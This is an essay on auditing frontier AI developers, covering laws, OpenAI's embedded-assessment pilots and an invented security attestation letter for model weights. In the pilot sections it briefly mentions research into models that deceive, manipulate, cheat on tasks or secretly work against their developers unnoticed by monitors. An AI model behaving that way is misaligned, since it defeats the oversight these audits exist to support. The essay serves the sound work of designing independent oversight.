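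The accord mentions cybersecurity mainly as something models might threaten. A company could hire an auditor to check whether its models break into other people's computers without asking whether anyone could break into its own computers and copy the weights. Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed the accord, although Amazon serves Anthropic's models to its own customers and so has copies to protect.

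Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism. But the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

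### Audits and redactions in AI laws

California's legislature had already passed a much more specific audit requirement in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and written a signed report on the developer's compliance and internal controls. The developer would have had to give the state's attorney general the full report on request and publish a copy, redacted only as reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or other legally confidential information.

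The audit would have covered the security of model weights, because the bill required developers to protect their models from unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. Developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those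 concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Under SB 53, the developer explains its own redactions, and no assessor has to confirm the explanation. A developer that cited "cybersecurity" to remove an embarrassing passage would be breaking the law, but nobody could tell without seeing the original. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows SB 53's approach.

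In the European Union, a regulator receives more information. Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and they send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The code also calls for independent security reviews in some circumstances, and the AI Office should receive any available reports from them.

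The public gets a summary of the developer's report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The developer can leave out details that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require anyone to publish the reviewer's opinion. It also respects existing confidentiality agreements between developers and reviewers, so a strict contract might keep a reviewer's findings even from the AI Office.

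### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

Since these laws leave so much to the developers, an assessor's rights depend mostly on its contract. Some of those contracts are now partly public. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. "Embedded" assessors work inside the company.

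The four are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and all will study how models behave or how OpenAI monitors them. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Choosing the largest run is sensible because it leaves OpenAI little room to offer an easy one.

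Two of the assessors have described their terms in some detail:

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks? | Might models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? |
| Time | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests, records of past runs and safety documents | Selected public and unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
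| Redactions OpenAI may request | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No results about internal-only models | Nothing based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

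Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes more of the contract's terms. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, though it covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee.

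Transluce refuses payment, which removes its most obvious reason to please OpenAI, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. The two intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor that hopes for more access has some of the same worries as one that hopes to be rehired. Transluce's promise to report which access requests OpenAI declined should help, because refusing would then have a downside for OpenAI too.

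The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Developers often use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests work well on the released models but badly on the internal one. The directors would learn this, but the public would see only the good results for the released models. Transluce could still say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions.

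Apollo's rule about employees is easier to defend, since financial auditors don't rely on interviews alone either. The rule also forces OpenAI to take a position, because if an employee tells Apollo about a problem and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Financial auditors similarly require written confirmation from management, but an auditor who can't get it may have to withhold an opinion.

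Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It will analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly so that OpenAI's own researchers can make safety improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work. Hiring a specialist to find problems is fine, but accreditation rules forbid ISO certifiers from selling advice on the systems they certify, and the same caution would make sense here.

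### How much access is enough

Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good picks and is glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do them, but he thinks they clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees on the facts, at least for its own pilot, saying its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a claim he finds plausible. If the claim is correct, a company can meet the accord's audit requirement with a study of model behaviour that does not cover security.

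Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made more specific complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on the approved list.

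OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has a reasonable security argument for keeping outsiders off Slack. Employees of any large company paste passwords, customer details and descriptions of unfixed flaws into their messages, and a thief who got into an assessor's account could search all of it. But OpenAI could let assessors search the messages on a monitored machine without letting them copy anything. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to justify on security grounds. An employee is unlikely to report that a manager hid a problem if the company has to be told first.

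The limits may already be affecting the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. This could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. This is a disappointing start, but outsiders know about it because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right essential to the agreement. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, readers might have seen an inconclusive report in the spring and assumed the question was simply hard to answer.

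### What a redaction statement can tell readers

A redaction statement is an assessor's public statement on whether the material removed from its report matters to its conclusions. It has to address both denied access and redaction. If a developer denies access, the assessor knows less and its conclusion may be wrong. Redacting a finished report doesn't change what the assessor knows, but it may mislead readers about the conclusion or prevent them from checking it.

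Suppose a developer removes its alarm settings from a security report. The assessor has seen the settings and thinks they are strict enough, so it can truthfully say that the redaction doesn't change its conclusion, although readers have to trust it. If the developer removes a paragraph about an emergency account that one engineer can use alone, the published report will make the company look safer than the assessor believes it is. The assessor should say so or refuse to sign. Apollo's terms are useful because they let it discuss a redaction's effect on its conclusions separately from the effect on readers.

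Both pilots give the assessor a right to comment on restrictions. A duty to comment would be much more informative, because when commenting is optional, a reader can't tell whether a silent assessor had nothing to report or wanted to stay on good terms with the developer.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of reports have an important redaction, and that assessors who are allowed to say so do so 60% of the time. Out of 100 reports, 12 would have an important redaction that nobody mentions, and 70 would have none. A report with no complaint from its assessor would therefore have a 12/82, or about 15%, chance of missing something important. If assessors instead had to sign a statement on whether anything important was missing from each report, and wrongly signed that nothing was in 5% of the cases where something was, the chance for a report declared complete would be 1.5/71.5, or about 2%.

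Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors use the same standard, readers will be able to compare contracts.

A redaction statement about security can help attackers in the same way as a qualified opinion, though it reveals less. Thieves who read that "the developer removed a finding that would change most readers' view of its defences" would not learn where the weakness is.

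### No published opinion on weight security

No frontier developer appears to have published an independent opinion on how well it protects its model weights. The SOC reports and ISO certificates cover related controls but don't give the public that opinion. OpenAI's pilots deal with model behaviour and monitoring.

Anthropic has made broader promises about outside review. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to publishing redacted risk reports and, in some circumstances, to having outside experts review them. Those reviewers should have no major conflicts of interest and should see the report with little or no redaction. They then publicly review Anthropic's reasoning. METR's earlier criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research suggests that such reviewers can be frank.

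This would be a good model for the public part of a security audit, but a reviewer of a risk report mostly judges an argument rather than testing whether the controls work. Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's early ASL-3 design, but Anthropic hasn't published their opinion, so the public can't use it to assess whether the controls work.

OpenAI's terms would also need to change before anyone used them for weight security. Nearly everything in a security report is non-public, so a developer with the right to request redaction of all non-public information could ask the assessor to remove almost every finding. Apollo's rule that OpenAI can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable is better, but it would settle few disputes, because a flaw in the defences is also useful to a thief and the developer could honestly object on that ground every time.

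If a night-shift engineer told the assessor that an emergency account skips the second approval, terms like Apollo's would let the assessor publish this only after finding the account in the access records or getting the developer to confirm it. Under terms like Transluce's, the developer could ask the assessor to remove the finding because it was non-public, and the assessor could then say publicly only that a restriction had affected its conclusions. The directors, who can order a repair, would still get the full finding. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the developer would learn that something had been left out, but not whether it concerned a minor server or the company's most valuable model.

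A security contract could avoid this by separating the details from the opinion. The developer would have wide rights to redact the full report, since hardly anyone outside needs the name of the account, but no right to edit the opinion. If the assessor thought the account was serious enough to qualify the opinion, the developer could ask for time to close it, but couldn't ask for a clean letter while the account was open.

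Without new legislation, the accord's signatories could put such a term in the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December and add the security of model weights to the scope. They have some reason to go slowly, because qualified security assessors are scarce and a hastily chosen one could let a badly protected file reach the wrong people. They could reasonably hire an auditor by the deadline and agree the security scope later, provided they said publicly that they had not yet agreed it.

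## A worked example of a security attestation letter

The assessor still has to decide what to put in the opinion, even if the developer can't edit it. The two letters below are invented, as are their criteria, the developer (Larkmoor AI), the assessor (Pell Assurance) and the company that runs some of Larkmoor's models (Tarn Cloud).

### A letter of three sentences

The shorter letter follows the usual pattern of a SOC 3 opinion:

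> We have examined management's assertion that Larkmoor AI's controls over model weights met the Weight Security Criteria from 1 January to 30 June 2027. We planned and performed our examination to obtain reasonable assurance about whether the assertion is fairly stated. In our opinion, management's assertion is fairly stated, in all material respects.

A real SOC 3 opinion usually fills about a page, but most of the extra text is standard wording about each side's responsibilities and the limits of any examination. A hospital reading either version would learn that Pell had examined Larkmoor's security and was satisfied, but not whether the examination covered unreleased models or whether Larkmoor had already tried two other assessors.

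### A letter of about 250 words

> *Opinion on the security of Larkmoor AI's model weights (invented example)*
>
> 1. We examined management's assertion that Larkmoor's controls met the public Weight Security Criteria, version 2.1, from 1 January to 30 June 2027.
> 2. The criteria cover theft by criminals and corporate spies, including with one employee's help, but not by states that single out Larkmoor.
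> 3. We covered every system holding frontier-model weights, including Tarn Cloud's, but not copies on customers' machines.
> 4. We obtained reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.
> 5. In our opinion, management's assertion is fairly stated, in all material respects.
> 6. Larkmoor refused two of our 61 access requests. We obtained the evidence we needed in other ways.
> 7. Emergency access required most of our attention because it bypasses normal approval. We compared every use with the storage records.
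> 8. We found six serious exceptions. Larkmoor fixed five, which passed our retests. Other controls limit the risk from the sixth.
> 9. Larkmoor asked us to omit details that could help attackers. They would not change a reasonable reader's view of our opinion.
> 10. In the past three years, Larkmoor has changed assessors once and ended one other engagement before an opinion.
> 11. Larkmoor, its staff and its main investors provided 9% of our revenue last year.
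> 12. This letter expires on 31 December 2027. It ends sooner if Larkmoor moves weights to a system we did not examine, replaces its access controls, confirms a theft of weights or misses a repair deadline we have set.
>
> Pell Assurance, 30 July 2027

The public criteria would have to define "serious"; otherwise Pell could lower the count by relabelling exceptions. Suppose they define a serious exception as one that removes a barrier between the weights and an attacker the criteria cover, while other barriers still hold. If no adequate barrier remained, the exception would be material and Pell could not give a clean opinion.

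### What readers and attackers learn from each line

| Line | What a reader learns | What an attacker could learn | How to limit the help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criteria and period | Which text to read and how old the evidence is | Almost nothing | Cite the public version and leave out Larkmoor's settings |
| 2. Attackers | Whether the letter covers the thieves the reader worries about | That Larkmoor may be easier for a state to rob | Name types of attacker, not methods that might work |
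| 3. Scope | That Pell looked beyond the products on sale | Which cloud company holds copies | Name the company only if the partnership is public |
| 4. Assurance | How strong the conclusion is | Nothing | Use the standard term |
| 5. Opinion | Pell's conclusion | Very little, if it is clean | Use the standard sentence |
| 6. Refusals | Whether Larkmoor restricted the work | Where its most sensitive files are, if Pell describes the requests | Give the number and the effect |
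| 7. Key matter | What was hardest to examine, and how Pell tested it | Where to start looking | Choose something every large company has, and name no systems |
| 8. Exceptions | How much went wrong and how much Larkmoor repaired | That a weakness remains | Give totals without places or dates |
| 9. Redactions | Whether the missing material matters | That Pell's file contains useful details | Give the reason for the omission, not the subject |
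| 10. Earlier assessors | Whether Larkmoor may have shopped for an opinion | Which other firms hold files, if Pell names them | Give numbers, and send the names to a regulator |
| 11. Fees | How much Pell depends on Larkmoor | Nothing about the defences | Give one percentage |
| 12. Expiry | When to stop relying on the letter | That the defences are changing, if a later notice explains why | Announce only that the letter has ended |

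Two lines in the letter can be harmless separately but dangerous together. If the unfixed exception involved emergency access, a thief could guess that by combining lines 7 and 8. Pell should therefore read the whole letter as a thief would before signing it. If the lines together revealed too much, Pell could choose another key matter or wait until the exception was fixed.

In line 6, the sentence about other evidence matters more than the count, because one of the two refusals out of 61 might have covered every backup server.

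An honest letter could have a much less favourable line 9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Pell could publish a similar table with broad headings such as "access records" and "alarm tests".

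Line 9 sets its threshold by a reasonable reader's view, which would make it harder for Pell to dismiss an awkward detail as unimportant. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used its own conclusions as the threshold, telling readers that, except where noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to them. METR admits that the companies also removed some interesting supporting details, and that it had a fairly high bar for opposing redactions because it relies on good relations with the companies.

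Companies could also silently leave that METR assessment before approving the use of any of their private information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company began and dropped out. Line 10 would reveal that kind of exit, though with no public register of engagements, Pell would have to rely largely on Larkmoor's written statement about its earlier assessors.

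Pell includes Larkmoor's staff and investors in line 11 because disclosing only fees can give the wrong impression. For example, Transluce received no money from AI developers as organisations in 2025. However, its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted.

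### Events that end the letter

SOC 3 opinions usually warn that controls may become inadequate later, without listing the changes that would make the opinion unreliable. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, has a field for "obsolescence criteria".

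The conditions that end the letter early have to be fairly narrow. Engineers at a frontier developer change something every day, so a letter that any change could end would be useless by August. Pell's letter has 22 weeks to run. If the chance of an event that ended it were 5% each week, the letter would have only a 32% chance (0.95²²) of lasting until December, compared with 80% if the weekly chance were 1%. When Larkmoor replaces its access controls, Pell could examine just the new ones and issue an updated letter.

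Someone also has to tell readers that the letter has ended. Larkmoor's contract could give it five days to notify Pell, which would then mark the letter as ended on a public status page. If the page gave no reason, a thief who had copied the weights wouldn't learn from it that Larkmoor had noticed. Some customers would fear a theft even if Larkmoor had only moved to a new data centre, but Pell could calm them by issuing the updated letter quickly.

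### The AEF-1 conditions

The lines on access, redactions and independence draw on AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published this standard and checklist on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve members of the forum and criticises their financial and personal ties to the AI industry.

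AEF-1 covers what an evaluator needs to do credible work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise these conditions:

- enough technical access, meaning at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

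AEF-1 also requires the evaluator to be independent. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any relevant conflicts. METR and Transluce have used AEF-1 in published evaluations. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, has based its own principles on it.

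For a security audit, the minimum access would have to be access logs, lists of staff accounts and permission to try to fetch a decoy file, instead of model queries. The conditions on time and control over methods would not need to change.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the independence checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. In one of his examples, METR's October assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

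His source is METR's own disclosures, so METR told readers something the checklist didn't require it to disclose. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts should cover a job offer. But a general duty is easier to overlook than a specific question, especially for someone who would rather not mention the offer.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose any shares they hold in it. This gap is more serious in a security audit, because a rival that controlled Pell could profit from an unfavourable letter about Larkmoor and might also learn about Larkmoor's defences. Larkmoor should refuse to hire an assessor controlled by a rival, even if the assessor discloses that control.

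The 250-word letter is too short to include all this, so Pell could publish a completed checklist with it, with extra questions covering the past four years. The answers should give people's roles but not their names, because a thief might target anyone who has read the full report.

### A finding that should wait

Suppose the sixth exception in the full report reads: "The alarm for large data transfers does not cover one backup server. Larkmoor must repair this by 30 September." Pell should keep both sentences out of the letter, because a thief could learn from them that a backup server lacks the alarm and that the gap may stay open until 30 September.

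Larkmoor's head of security should hear about the flaw the day Pell finds it. The directors' committee should get the full description and the repair deadline, so that it can ask in October whether the flaw was fixed. If the server belongs to Tarn, it needs the technical details too. A regulator or insurer entitled to the full report needs to know how serious the flaw is and when the repair is due, but probably not which server it affects. The public should get a short description once Larkmoor has repaired the alarm, checked its other servers and passed a retest.

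The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for time limits on developers' redactions. Time limits are sensible for most secrets, because temporary redactions can easily become permanent. But if Pell had to publish this flaw on a fixed date and Larkmoor had not yet repaired it, Pell would be helping thieves. A missed repair deadline should instead make the letter expire, as line 12 provides. Larkmoor would then have a strong reason to finish on time, and the public would still not learn where the flaw was.

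### If Tarn refuses access

Suppose Tarn won't let Pell test its servers. Pell could read Tarn's SOC 2 report, which might be enough for physical security and hardware disposal but probably wouldn't cover who can read Larkmoor's weights. Under the AICPA's attestation standards, an assessor who can't get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion if the possible effects are material but limited, and disclaims an opinion if they could be widespread.

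If Tarn holds Larkmoor's most capable models, Pell should disclaim an opinion, because strong controls elsewhere would not make up for untested servers. Pell could write: "Tarn Cloud did not let us test servers that hold Larkmoor's most capable models. We therefore express no opinion on management's assertion."

If Tarn holds only an old model that is weaker than ones anybody can download, a theft there would do little harm. Pell could then qualify the opinion by adding "except for the possible effects of any weaknesses at Tarn Cloud, which we could not test".

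Larkmoor might suggest leaving Tarn out of the scope to get a clean letter. Pell could agree only if line 3 clearly excluded Tarn, and it should decline if most readers would still think the letter covered Larkmoor's main models. Larkmoor could avoid the problem by requiring audit access in its contract with Tarn before sending any weights.

### If Pell finds a serious exception a week before signing

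Suppose that on 23 July Pell discovers an emergency account that one engineer can use alone to read weights. The opinion depends on when Larkmoor opened the account and whether anything else would have stopped a theft:

| What Pell establishes | Opinion |
|---|---|
| The account dates from March, and nothing else would have stopped the engineer | Qualified |
| Many systems have had such accounts since March, with nothing else to stop a theft | Adverse |
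| The account dates from March, but the limit on outgoing data would have stopped the theft | Clean, with seven serious exceptions instead of six |
| Larkmoor opened the account on 10 July | Clean for January to June, with an added paragraph about the account |

The opinion would stay qualified even if Larkmoor closed the account before 30 July, because the letter covers January to June and an engineer could have copied the weights in April. Pell should still wait until the account is closed before publishing. It could then write: "In our opinion, except that one engineer could read some weights without a second approval from March to June, Larkmoor's controls met the criteria in all material respects."

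Unlike the clean opinion, which is about management's assertion, this sentence is about the controls themselves. The PCAOB's attestation standard ordinarily requires this change of subject when an assessor finds a material failure, so that readers get a clear account of the failure.

The account from July is awkward because the opinion on January to June would be correct, but without the added paragraph, readers in August would probably assume that things had stayed the same. The PCAOB's standard also requires assessors to consider events between the end of the period and the date of their report, and some are important enough that leaving them out would mislead readers.

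A week may be too short to find out when the account appeared, who used it and whether others exist. In that case Pell should postpone the letter, even if Larkmoor has promised it to a customer by the end of July. Larkmoor might prefer to dismiss Pell and start again with another firm. Pell's engagement would then have to be included in line 10 of the next letter, in the count of engagements that Larkmoor ended before the auditor gave an opinion.
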